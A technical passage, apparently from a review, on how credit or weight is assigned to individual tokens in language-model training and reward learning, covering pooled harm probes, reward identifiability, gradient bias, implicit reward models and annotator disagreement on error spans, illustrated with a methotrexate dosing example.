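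A similar reply applies to statements that are dangerous only in combination. Token advantages assign most of the blame to the statement that completes the pair, so reversing the order would shift the blame to the other statement. This is good enough for training, since avoiding either statement prevents the harm, but it doesn't mean that the second statement alone causes the harm.

Equal credit still requires expertise here. The reward has to be lower when the warning is missing, so someone must know that the answer needed one. The advantage of equal credit is that this person doesn't also have to decide where the warning belonged.

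### Probes that pool evidence

Harm detectors offer a partial test of how concentrated the evidence of harm is. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic gives the most weight to the most suspicious tokens. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) found that such probes can raise false alarms when a harmless conversation contains sensitive biological terms.

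Their probe also averages its scores over sliding windows of 16 tokens. But instead of favouring the single most suspicious window, it averages the eight highest-scoring ones:

score = (1/8) · Σ (the eight highest window scores)

A second part of the training loss penalises uneven scores among the suspicious windows in harmless conversations. The researchers don't apply this penalty to harmful conversations, because it made detection worse there. They point out that the evidence in a harmful conversation may lie in separate places, such as a request and a later elaboration.

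When set to flag 1 percent of harmless conversations, the new probe caught about 36 percent more of the harmful ones than strong earlier probes that also work while the model is writing. This suggests that relying on the most suspicious spot is a mistake. But the new probe also beat one that weights every token equally on both sets of biology conversations, so equal weighting wasn't the best approach either.

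The result is weaker evidence for widely spread harm than it appears. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so the eight highest-scoring windows can all come from one 23-token passage, in conversations that average about 3,000 tokens. A single token with an extreme score can raise all eight. A probe's score at one token can also reflect everything the model has read so far, so a short burst of high scores may result from a combination of earlier statements.

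The advantage also shrank outside weapons-related topics. On general high-stakes conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens, the new probe was only slightly better than Cunningham and colleagues' design and trailed the best method by up to 1.4 points. He, Sel and colleagues suggest that the shorter texts and looser definitions of "high stakes" in those datasets gave the probe less sustained evidence to pool.

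## Can the weights be learned without bias?

Equal weights are predictable, whereas learned weights can be systematically wrong in ways that more data won't fix. Researchers use the word "bias" for several problems. Many sets of weights may fit the results equally well, making the choice among them arbitrary. The weights may push training towards something other than the reward. The learning procedure may also pick up a shortcut, such as a phrase that happened to accompany good answers in the training data.

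### One result, many splits

Suppose a model ends the methotrexate directions with "once a week", which has a reward of 1, or "once a day", which has a reward of 0. The table shows two ways to divide these rewards among the tokens.

| Token | Split A | Split B |
|---|---|---|
| once | 1 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 |
| week | 0 | 1 |
| day | −1 | 0 |

"Once a week" gets (1, 0, 0) in split A and (0, 0, 1) in split B. Both splits add up to 1 for "once a week" and to 0 for "once a day", so they would fit any further results for these two answers equally well.

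The same thing happens with any text. Let r and r′ be two splits that give the same total for every complete answer. For each prefix, add up the differences between them so far:

Φ(prefix) = Σ (r′ − r), over all the tokens in the prefix

A prefix has only one history, because it consists of the very tokens that led to it. The sum therefore depends only on the prefix. Each new token adds one more difference, so:

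r′(token) = r(token) + Φ(prefix + token) − Φ(prefix)

Φ is 0 before the answer begins, because there is nothing to add up, and 0 at the end, because the totals are equal. Any two splits that fit the results therefore differ only by a function of the prefix. Conversely, for any Φ that is 0 at both ends, its changes cancel within every answer, so the totals stay the same. In the example, Φ is −1 after "once" and after "once a".

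Researchers call this change potential shaping. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that it affects a total only through the values of Φ at the start and end, so it leaves the best behaviour unchanged. In text, Φ can take any value at every unfinished prefix, so a single 1,000-token answer leaves 999 free choices. A board game leaves fewer, because histories that meet at the same position, as they do in Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's proof, must share one value.

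### What comparisons can reveal

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out how much each kind of data, even in unlimited amounts, leaves undetermined about the reward. Its theorems cover general decision problems with discounted rewards, and the proof above gives the matching result for text. The table leaves out rewards for tokens that never occur, which no data can determine.

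| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Exact total rewards of whole answers | Any Φ that is 0 at the start |
| Noisy comparisons of whole answers | The same, plus a constant added to every total |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Nothing |

They also show that anything calculated from the data is ambiguous in the same way. A better algorithm can't recover the one true split from comparisons of whole answers, because the comparisons don't contain it.

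Noise in the comparisons helps show how much better one answer is than another. If people choose one answer over another 90 percent of the time, the logistic formula behind DPO gives a reward difference of 2.2. If they always choose the better answer, the comparisons show only which answer is better, not by how much, so a deadly error can look no worse than a clumsy phrase.

This works only if people's choices follow the formula. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study the related task of inferring what people want from what they do. They argue that no simple formula fully captures human behaviour, and that a small error in the formula might cause a large error in the inferred reward.

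### Assumptions that give a unique answer

One way to remove the ambiguity is to have people compare fragments. Skalse and colleagues note that their result for fragments relies on very flexible comparisons, including between a single step and nothing. A pharmacist would have to say whether "once" is better than no word, which hardly makes sense. Most people would probably imagine how the sentence continues and judge that instead.

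Another way to get a unique answer is to specify which model continues the text. A token's advantage depends only on the total rewards and on how that model continues, so splits A and B lead to the same advantages. If the model always writes "once a" and then chooses "week" or "day" with equal probability, "week" has an advantage of 0.5, "day" has −0.5, and the earlier words have 0. If the model instead writes "week" 99.5 percent of the time, "week" has an advantage of 0.005 and "day" has −0.995. The advantages are unique for a given model, but they change if the model changes.

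DPO's log ratio relies on a similar convention. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, however the true reward is split, some log ratio leads to exactly the same preferences. With β at 1 and a reference model that gives "week" and "day" equal probability, perfect training gives "week" a log ratio of 0.38 and "day" a log ratio of −0.62. These differ by 1, as the rewards do, but they don't match the advantages.

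A third option is to restrict which hidden labels are possible. The weakest-link theorem does this by assuming that one wrong step makes the whole solution wrong. This assumption suits math better than medical instructions in which two statements are dangerous only together.

Combining different kinds of data can also help. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources that leave different things undetermined will together leave less undetermined than either does alone, but they add that most sources seem to have similar gaps. Data from several environments would be more useful, though it isn't obvious what a second environment would be for a language model, since writing always works by adding a token to the prefix.

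Even with a convention in place, token credit depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) points out that "But" can form different tokens depending on the punctuation attached to it. One tokenizer might split "methotrexate" into two pieces and another into four. This changes the number and sizes of the credits but not the value of the whole step, which is an argument for assigning credit to steps.

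The ambiguity matters more for weights than for rewards. Splits A and B train the same best behaviour when used as rewards. But if a developer weights each token by the size of its reward, split A puts all the weight in "once a week" on "once", and split B puts it all on "week". Weighting also makes the totals unequal. If the last token counts double, "once a week" totals 1 in split A but 2 in split B.

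### Weights that act as rewards

Even if everyone agreed on the right weights, using them could distort training. In REINFORCE with a baseline, each token contributes

update = w · (R − b) · ∇ log p(token)

Here R is the reward for the answer, w is the token's weight, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The baseline, b, is typically the average reward of other answers to the same question. Developers subtract it to reduce noise, and doing so shouldn't change the average update.

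With equal weights it doesn't. At any given prefix, the average of the gradients over all possible tokens v is zero:

Σᵥ p(v) · ∇ log p(v) = Σᵥ ∇p(v) = ∇ Σᵥ p(v) = ∇1 = 0

The first step uses ∇ log p = ∇p / p, and the last holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. If w depends only on the prefix, as token entropy does, it is the same for every token in the sum, so the average is still zero and the baseline still drops out.

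If the weight depends on the token, the sum becomes

Σᵥ p(v) · w(v) · ∇ log p(v) = Σᵥ w(v) · ∇p(v) = ∇ Σᵥ w(v) · p(v)

with the weights held constant. This is the gradient of the average weight, and it usually isn't zero. Training now favours or discourages heavily weighted tokens whether or not they affect the result, as if the weight were an extra reward.

For example, suppose "But" and "So" each have a probability of 0.5 and always lead to the same results, so training should leave them alone. "But" has a weight of 2 and "So" has a weight of 1. The gradient of the log probability with respect to the raw score for "But" is 0.5 when the model writes "But" and −0.5 when it writes "So". The average push towards "But" is therefore

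(0.5 × 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 × 0.5) · (R − b) = 0.25 · (R − b)

The model gradually learns to write "But" at prefixes that usually lead to good answers, where R − b is positive on average, and to avoid it at prefixes that usually lead to bad answers.

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, analyse a common case of this. The software that generates answers often computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. To correct for this, developers multiply each token's update by the ratio of the two probabilities, and many cap the ratio to limit noise. The average gradient is zero with the full ratio, but capping makes it nonzero. Han and Hu prove that subtracting the group's mean reward then generally leaves a bias equal to the covariance between the reward and the sum of the tokens' nonzero average gradients.

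Subtracting the average weighted gradient at each prefix removes the bias. In the example that average is 0.25, so "But" gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and "So" gets −0.5 − 0.25 = −0.75, and the two cancel. The calculation needs a weight for every token in the vocabulary, including those the model didn't write. Capped ratios provide these weights with little compute, but an annotator who marks finished answers can't provide them. A baseline equal to the expected reward at that exact prefix would also remove the push in this example, but it requires a good value model.

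Some methods avoid the problem by choosing tokens at random. *Not all tokens are needed (NAT)* (2026) proves that if the software keeps a token with a probability of 0.2 and multiplies its update by 5, the average update is the same as when training on every token. *PS-PPO* (2026) makes the same correction when it cuts answers off at random points. "Unbiased" in these papers means equal to uniform weighting on average. A developer could keep "week" more often than other words, but the correction would shrink its updates to match, so "week" would get no extra emphasis on average.

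### Weights that reverse an update

A weight that depends only on the prefix passes the baseline test, but it can still move parameters in the wrong direction because a language model uses the same parameters at every prefix. Suppose one parameter has a gradient of +1 at one prefix and −2 at another. The sum is −1, so training should lower the parameter. With weights of 1 and 0, the sum is +1, so training raises the parameter. If every prefix had its own parameters, positive weights would change only the size of each adjustment.

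Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, found a similar problem in standard reinforcement learning. Many algorithms discount future rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay. The correct update for maximizing this discounted return also multiplies the gradient at step t by γᵗ, but the popular implementations they reviewed omit this weight. They prove that the resulting update may not be the gradient of any function, so there may be no quantity that training steadily improves.

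Their proof uses a task with two choices, both of which must be right to earn a reward of 1. If the parameters θ₁ and θ₂ control the probabilities p₁ and p₂ of choosing correctly, the chance of success is p₁p₂. With weights w₁ and w₂ on the two choices, the updates are

F₁ = w₁ · p₁′ · p₂ and F₂ = w₂ · p₁ · p₂′

where p₁′ and p₂′ are the rates at which each probability changes with its parameter. For F₁ and F₂ to be the slopes of a single function, F₁ must change with θ₂ at the same rate as F₂ changes with θ₁. Those rates are w₁p₁′p₂′ and w₂p₁′p₂′, which are equal only if the weights are equal. Nota and Thomas use the weights γ and 1, but the calculation works for any pair. This task still improves with training, because each choice has its own parameter.

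In another of their examples, one parameter sets the probability p of the same action in every situation, and γ is 0, so only immediate rewards count. The two situations that matter contribute 2p(1 − p) and −4p(1 − p) to the update, which are the +1 and −2 from before, multiplied by 2p(1 − p). The sum is always negative, so p falls towards 0, where the rewards add up to −99, even though they would add up to 99 if p were 1.

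In this case, equal weights cause the failure, and the correct weights for γ = 0 are 1 and 0. Language model developers usually don't discount, so equal weights give them the correct gradient and unequal weights need a justification.

*An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings* (2018) shows the danger using a small simulated world in which the learner can't tell some situations apart. With approximate weights on the situations, the learner ended up with a worse policy than it started with, even though its value estimates were exact. With the correct weights, it found the best policy available to it.

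All these examples were built to make weighting fail, so they don't show how often it harms the training of real models. Entropy weights did somewhat better than equal weights in some of the experiments on math problems, so a biased update can still be useful.

### Rewards that depend on wording

A model may fail to learn even a well-defined target. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO's implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which add a small output layer that turns the network's internal representation of an answer into a number. Both kinds of reward model can start from the same language model and learn from the same data with the same loss.

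In one experiment, the researchers asked models whether they agreed with various statements. They wrote four answers that expressed agreement and four that expressed disagreement, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked these answers perfectly. The researchers then reworded the answers without changing their meaning. The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so they ranked nearly every reworded pair backwards.

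The bias arises because training raises the probability of the preferred answer's tokens, which makes other words that fit there less likely, since the probabilities at each position must add up to 1. If people prefer directions that say "once a week", training can lower the reward for "weekly". An explicit model can avoid this because answers with similar meanings tend to have similar internal representations.

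Razin and colleagues prove that if answers are one word long and training leaves the internal representations unchanged, an implicit model's accuracy on words that never appeared in training stays at exactly 50 percent, however long it trains.

They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The models had to check whether a route through a network visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit model judged 99.3 percent of new pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit model, but couldn't produce any correct routes.

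The experiment with reworded answers is artificial, since the models saw only eight different answers. In a larger test, the researchers trained six language models on preferences from general chat. Implicit rewards were usually less accurate than explicit ones on paraphrased or translated answers, but they did as well or better on math and code. So implicit rewards seem to have trouble with changes in wording rather than with all unfamiliar text. The tests scored whole answers, so they are only indirect evidence about the credit for each token.

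### Good rankings, poor locations

Gao and colleagues tested that credit more directly by comparing ordinary implicit rewards with their own version, which learns from every prefix. They used each to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 answers to a math problem, and to find the first wrong step in solutions from ProcessBench. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in the first test and the average F1 in the second.

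| Base model | Picking answers: ordinary | Picking answers: every prefix | Finding errors: ordinary | Finding errors: every prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.1 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.4 | 8.6 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 20.7 | 30.0 | 38.3 |

For three of the four models, the two methods were almost equally good at picking answers, but the ordinary rewards were clearly worse at finding errors. Ambiguity in how the total is split would produce this pattern, because picking an answer requires only the total.

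However, the candidate answers came from the same model as the training data, while the ProcessBench solutions had a different format, so some of the gap could come from unfamiliar formatting. A fairer test would use solutions in the training data's format in which people had marked the wrong steps.

Poor credit assignment also affected later training. When Gao and colleagues added ordinary implicit rewards to GRPO with the smallest Qwen model, its average score on five sets of math problems was 13.3, compared with 14.5 for GRPO alone. With rewards trained at every prefix instead, the score was 16.3. But with the smallest Llama model, even the ordinary rewards helped slightly, raising the score from 4.2 to 4.5.

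The reward model got better at picking answers when the researchers gave later prefixes more weight in its loss, and better at finding errors when they gave earlier prefixes more weight. They don't claim that their token credits are unbiased. They describe the change in score at each token as a useful local signal, not as an estimate of how much the token changes the chance of success. They keep updating the reward model because the model being trained continues prefixes differently as it learns.

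### Credit that shifts during training

In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) tracked how token credit changes during training. Their method multiplies each token's implicit reward by a credit before summing the rewards. A small network sets the credit from the size of the implicit reward and the reference model's entropy, and the credits in each answer average 1.

Early in training, the credits had a correlation of 0.493 with their final values. Only 33.6 percent of the tokens in the top fifth at the start were still there at the end, compared with about 20 percent expected by chance. A developer who calculated the weights early and then kept them fixed would have emphasised mostly different tokens from those in the final top fifth.

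Zhao and colleagues conclude that early credit is noisy and that weights should be updated as the model changes. The correlation with the final credits rises steadily to 1, but it has to end there because the last comparison is between the final credits and themselves, and credits can stabilize without being correct. Feedback is another risk, since a token with a large implicit reward can get more credit, which leads to larger updates and perhaps an even larger reward. Jia and colleagues guarded against a similar loop by treating their weights as constants.

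The test results are mixed. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Se-DPO won 50.6 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, compared with 40.8 percent for DPO and 41.2 percent for a version with fixed credits. But on MT-Bench, another such test, it scored 6.9, below DPO's 8.2. Updating the credits changes what the model learns, but these scores don't show that the credits are more accurate.

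Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that potential shaping allows other splits and adopt DPO's log ratio as a convention. They treat their loss as an approximation because the prefix-dependent terms that cancel in ordinary DPO do not cancel when the credits differ.

### How to test for bias

Weights can be unbiased only relative to a target, such as a token's effect on the result or its stakes. Once developers have defined the target, including which model continues the text, every token has one correct value, and the learned weights are unbiased if they match those values on average. A high correlation between the learned and correct values isn't enough to show this, because a procedure could overrate every connecting word by the same amount and still rank most tokens well.

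A simulated pharmacy would make a good test. A program would use the drug, dose, schedule and patient to calculate the harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The learning procedure would receive only the directions and the total harm. The researchers would then replace individual tokens, let a fixed model continue the text, and compare the measured effects with the learned ones.

The training data should include a decoy phrase. For instance, most safe directions could end with "store in a dry place", which the program ignores. The harm is already determined before the model writes those words, so their true effect is zero and any credit they receive is bias. The researchers could also replace "once a week" with "weekly", which should receive the same total credit, and repeat the training with a different model continuing the text.

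This test needs relatively few rollouts per token because it averages over many tokens. With 100 continuations on each side of a replacement, the standard error for one token is at most 0.07, too large to reveal a bias of 0.01. Averaging over 1,000 separate tokens reduces it to about 0.002. Doses, connecting words and formatting need separate averages, because overrated and underrated tokens could otherwise cancel out. The causal labels that Li, Kang and colleagues used to test entropy come close to what this test needs, but they record only whether an answer became wrong, and the group used them to rank tokens.

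Gradient bias needs its own test, and in a small enough setting that test could be exact. With a vocabulary of 10 tokens and answers of four tokens, there are only 10,000 possible answers. Researchers could calculate the average weighted update over all of them and compare it with the direction that reduces expected harm fastest. If the angle between the two is more than 90 degrees, a small step along the weighted update increases expected harm.

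## Is disagreement between annotators noise or information?

In a simulated pharmacy, researchers could calculate how much each token matters. For real text, they usually have only annotators' marks, and annotators often mark different words in the same answer. Researchers should average out these differences if they are mistakes, but averaging discards useful information if the differences come from what annotators know or need.

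### Measuring agreement on spans

Suppose a model wrongly writes "Take 10 mg of methotrexate once a day", and two pharmacists, Ana and Ben, mark the error. Ana marks "day" and Ben marks "once a day", so they agree on six of the eight words.

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of words both of them marked by the number at least one of them marked:

IoU = 1 / 3 = 0.33

F1 divides twice the shared words by the total size of the two sets of marks:

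F1 = (2 × 1) / (1 + 3) = 0.50

For any two sets of marks, F1 = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU). An IoU of 0.43 therefore corresponds to an F1 of about 0.60, so comparing an IoU score directly with an F1 score would be misleading.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Ana marked one-eighth of the words and Ben three-eighths. If they had picked words at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 1/8 × 3/8 + 7/8 × 5/8 = 0.59 of the words. They agreed on 0.75, so kappa is 0.38.

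The table also shows the scores if the sentence is part of a 100-word answer and neither pharmacist marks anything else.

| Measure | Sentence alone | 100-word answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words treated alike | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| IoU | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Nearly all of the 0.98 agreement comes from harmless words that neither pharmacist would have marked. Correcting for chance agreement also matters in real data. In *ENOKI* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026), two people independently marked unsupported statements in 100 long answers. They agreed on about 80 percent of characters, but kappa was only 0.58, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 52 percent agreement.

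The score also depends on the unit of counting. In characters, "day" is 3 of the 10 in "once a day", so IoU falls to 0.30. Some researchers instead count two spans as a match if they share at least one character, which would give Ana and Ben an F1 of 1.

In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary kappa doesn't suit span annotation, because it needs a fixed list of items to label and annotators can place any number of spans anywhere. Treating every word or character as an item gets around this, but then long spans dominate the score. They use an F1 score that gives partial credit for partial overlap, and a measure called gamma, which can also credit nearby spans that don't touch.

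Different measures of agreement can rank the same types of problem in opposite orders. In *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (Al Sikaiti and Kochmar, 2026), four people marked problems in sections of research papers. For citation formatting, kappa was 0.83 and F1 was 0.49. For unclear connections between cited works, kappa was 0.33 and F1 was 0.69. Kappa compared individual tokens, while F1 measured whether spans overlapped. Two people can notice the same weak paragraph but highlight quite different amounts of it. These figures come from only 10 documents, so they don't show how often the measures diverge.

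### Boundaries, errors and importance

Ana and Ben disagree only about where the error starts and ends, and both would stop the prescription. If Ben also marked "10 mg" as too high and Ana thought it was fine, they would disagree about whether it was an error. They would disagree about how serious an error is if both marked "day", but Ana called it critical and Ben called it minor because he expected someone to catch it.

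These disagreements need different remedies. A written rule, such as "mark the shortest phrase that contains the error", can settle most disagreements about boundaries. The official prescribing information can settle many disputes about errors. Disputes about importance are harder to settle by looking something up, as with the air traffic controllers who disagreed about how serious a dropped condition was.

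Translation data gives a rough idea of how much each kind contributes. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared three independent rounds of professional annotation on English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations. The table shows the average F1 between rounds.

| What counts as agreement | F1 |
|---|---|
| Spans share at least one character | 0.51 |
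| Overlap, counted in characters | 0.43 |
| Spans overlap and both annotators call the error major | 0.45 |
| Spans overlap and both call it minor | 0.33 |
| Spans overlap and both call it a mistranslation | 0.37 |
| Spans overlap and both call it awkward | 0.19 |

F1 rises only from 0.43 to 0.51 when boundaries are almost entirely ignored, so most of the disagreement must be about which passages contain errors rather than where those errors start and end. This split is approximate because counting characters gives long spans more weight. Annotators also agree less on minor errors and awkward phrasing, where taste matters more.

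Annotators disagree about errors even when they don't have to locate them. In *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), five people judged whether each output contained a hallucination. Many outputs received split votes, and the organisers concluded that their annotators had no consensus about hallucinations.

People agree much more when the task shows them where to look. The annotators for *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) saw an original text next to an edited version and decided whether the edit had introduced a hallucination. Their average kappa was 0.83.

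A clear rule can have the same effect. Almaghout and colleagues report agreement above 0.90 on the overall scores for translations into Egyptian Arabic, far higher than for most languages. About 60 percent of these translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and the instructions told annotators to give a zero to any translation in the wrong variety.

In their own collection, by contrast, the two rounds of scores for Hindi and Thai agreed no better than chance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed far more with one round than with the other, so the researchers suspect that something went wrong in one round. If so, the disagreement is noise, though agreement with a model can't prove which round was faulty.

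### Errors that annotators missed

An unmarked word can mean that an annotator checked it and found it correct, or that the annotator never noticed it. Agreement scores treat both cases alike. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) separated them by giving professional translators marked text and letting them keep, change, delete or add marks. The translators didn't know whether the existing marks were their own, a colleague's or a machine's. In two documents, the researchers also planted false marks on words that no earlier annotator had considered wrong.

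| Response | Own marks | Colleague's marks | Planted false marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 81–83% | 62–67% | 13–25% |
| Changed | 6–8% | 12–13% | 4–5% |
| Deleted | 10–11% | 21–25% | 71–82% |
| New marks per 100 existing ones | 30–41 | 55–59 | not reported |

When the same translators worked independently, agreement between their marks was low, with a character-level F1 of only 0.31 to 0.35. Yet when they reviewed a colleague's marks, they kept almost two-thirds unchanged and deleted at most a quarter. Much of the apparent disagreement must come from errors that one person marked and the other overlooked or didn't bother to mark. The translators also added many marks when they reviewed their own earlier work, which suggests that their first reading was incomplete.

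Some of this acceptance was probably deference, since the annotators also kept some of the false marks planted at random, and one translator kept 79 percent of them. If annotators delete a colleague's bad marks as reliably as they deleted the planted ones, the share of a colleague's marks they disagree with is 25.3/0.823, or 31 percent, for Chinese to English, and 20.9/0.708, or 30 percent, for English to German. The true share could be higher, because a colleague's doubtful mark is more convincing than a random one.

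A second look didn't bring people close to full agreement either. When one translator revised their own marks and another revised a third translator's, F1 between the two revised sets was still only 0.36 to 0.39. Either they still missed errors or they disagreed about what counts as one.

These results help explain why agreement was much higher in *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 4,000 Arabic questions and model-written answers. An expert marked the errors in each answer, and a reviewer then checked the work. Their agreement on which text was wrong was 0.88 by character-level F1 and 0.83 by IoU. Their agreement on whether an answer contained an error had a kappa of 0.92.

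The reviewers checked records that already contained the expert's marks, so 0.88 measures how far they accepted those marks, although the researchers call the review independent. The task was also easier than judging translations, because the questions were factual, each had a verified answer, and annotators followed a rule to mark the shortest text that fully identified the error. For example, when an answer named the right chapter of the Quran but gave verse 29 instead of 77, the expert marked only "29".

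### Models that match the labels better than people

Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition, asked teams to find hallucinated spans in model-written answers in 14 languages. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry with the best average rank. The team also marked the English practice answers by hand and compared their marks with the official labels. Their marks had an average intersection over union (IoU) of 0.43, with individual scores from 0.37 to 0.48, while their best system scored 0.57.

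The official labels are a majority vote of people's marks, so the results don't show that the system finds hallucinations better than people do. Huang and colleagues suspect that their own scores were low because they lacked the exact reference pages and may have followed different guidelines from the official annotators.

Their experiments support the first explanation. A system that extracted suspect passages scored 0.41 without any retrieved documents, about the same as the human team, and 0.55 when it could read search results. Guidelines may also have mattered. The human team had no training on the official labels, while the system that scored 0.57 used a prompt the researchers had automatically tuned against them, so it could pick up the annotators' habits, such as how much text to include in a span.

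Reference labels can also be wrong. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) combined six sets of human marks and tested GPT-5-mini on them. The model's marks at least partly overlapped 7,542 of the 10,066 reference spans (74.9 percent), but the boundaries often differed greatly. Spans that were too long exceeded the reference by an average of 23 words, and those that were too short fell 31 words short. A strict score would count much of these overlaps as failure, even though the model had found the right passage.

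The other 2,524 spans had no overlap. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort them by cause, and it attributed 64 percent to human labelling errors. If that is right, about 16 percent of all the reference spans are wrong. But no expert checked GPT-5.4's classifications, and the researchers describe the proportions as approximate. GPT-5.4 and the detector both come from OpenAI, so they may share the weaknesses that led the detector to miss these spans. GPT-5.4 also saw only cases in which a person and the detector disagreed, so it could not find bad labels among the spans they both marked.

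Some of these "errors" may be disagreements about importance. In one of the six sets, annotators had labeled spans as questionable, benign or unwanted. Huang and Lane reduced these labels to hallucinated or not hallucinated, which discards the distinction between a harmless addition and a harmful one.

Kasner and colleagues checked 108 error marks made by paid online workers, who had passed a qualifying test, on short reports about weather, phones and football matches. The researchers judged 49 marks correct, 4 partly correct and 31 incorrect. Another 17 had the wrong category, and 7 were impossible to decide. The researchers also examined marks by language models, and even the correct ones had only 51 percent character overlap with the workers' marks, ignoring categories. So the workers marked some things that weren't errors and probably missed others that were. However, only one researcher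 judged each mark, so these verdicts are also open to dispute.

### Useful marks without agreement

The best evidence for treating disagreement as information comes from *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. Four annotators compared pairs of long answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, gave reasons, and then chose the better answer. On 100 items that all four annotated, their choices had a kappa of 0.47, but their agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible.

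The researchers reply that the annotators weren't asked to mark every fault, so each might have endorsed marks that only others made. Low agreement therefore doesn't mean that they objected to each other's marks. The experiment didn't test whether they would have endorsed them, but the translators who kept most of their colleagues' marks make it plausible.

The marks became training data through a chain of edits. Llama received an answer with one annotator's highlights and reasons, then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, producing a new version of the whole answer after each edit. If an annotator disliked a vague opening and a repeated point, the chain would contain the original, a version with a better opening, and a version with both problems fixed. Each two neighbouring versions formed a preference pair, with the later one preferred. The method never merged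 the annotators' marks, so one person's unusual complaint could still lead to an edit.

The researchers obtained 1,303 such pairs from 277 answers. Highlighting and comparing two answers took 455 seconds on average, 9 percent longer than the 419 seconds for comparing them without highlighting.

Human judges then compared the trained models' answers. The table shows the resulting Elo ratings, in which only the differences between models matter. The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between each model's rating and the best model's.

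| Training | Elo | Difference from the best |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
| Imitating the fully edited answers | 1377 | −310 to −70 |
| Ordinary preferences between two answers | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| First edit only | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Original against fully edited answer | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| Chain of edits, cut to 277 pairs | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
| Chain of edits, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | – |

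The gap of 169 points between the full chain and ordinary preferences means judges would prefer the chain-trained model's answer about 73 percent of the time. At the other end of the interval, a gap of 4 points, they would prefer it only 51 percent of the time. The sample is small, with four people making 263 comparisons on 40 prompts. But with a GPT-4-based judge, the gap was even larger on 138 prompts, 1629 against 1376, so the improvement is probably real.

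Extra pairs don't explain the result, because the chain did almost as well when cut to 277 pairs. The comparison is slightly unfair because the model trained on ordinary preferences, unlike the other preference-trained models, did not first learn to imitate the fully edited answers. But imitation alone didn't help, so this probably made little difference.

A more serious problem is that rewriting alone may have caused most of the improvement. The researchers didn't test a chain in which Llama rewrote its answers without any marks, or with marks on random passages. They also didn't compare separate marks with merged ones. The results show that marks can be useful when annotators hardly ever choose the same span, but they don't show that the differences between annotators made the marks useful.

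### Soft labels and the lone expert

Most datasets reduce several people's marks to a majority vote. Mu-SHROOM kept a second version, called soft labels, that records the share of annotators who marked each character:

sᵢ = annotators who marked character i / all annotators

Suppose five pharmacists read the methotrexate directions. Three mark "day" and one marks "once a day". The fifth marks "day" and "10", because she knows the patient's kidneys are failing and that even a weekly dose of 10 mg could be dangerous.

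| Word | Soft label | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| once | 0.2 | 0 |
| a | 0.2 | 0 |
| day | 1.0 | 1 |

The majority vote erases the only warning about the dose. A detector trained on soft labels can keep it. If p is the detector's prediction for a character, its loss is

loss = −s · log p − (1 − s) · log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p equals s. The detector learns to give "10" a score of 0.2 instead of 0.

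Whether 0.2 should trigger an alarm depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm. If a missed error does 40 units of harm and an unnecessary check does 1, checking is worthwhile whenever the probability of an error exceeds 1/41, or about 2.4 percent. A majority vote sets the threshold at 50 percent, which makes sense only if a false alarm is as harmful as a missed error.

But the share of annotators who marked a word isn't the probability that it is wrong. In the table, "once" has the same soft label as "10", although the mark on "once" reflects a habit of marking longer phrases and the mark on "10" could save a life. A word that one annotator marked carelessly would also get 0.2. Soft labels record that someone disagreed, but not who or why.

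Averaging has a drawback even when all disagreement is noise. Suppose each annotator independently notices a real error 40 percent of the time and wrongly marks a harmless word 5 percent of the time.

| Rule for flagging a word | Real errors flagged | Harmless words flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator marks it | 40% | 5% |
| At least three of five mark it | 32% | 0.1% |
| At least one of five marks it | 92% | 23% |

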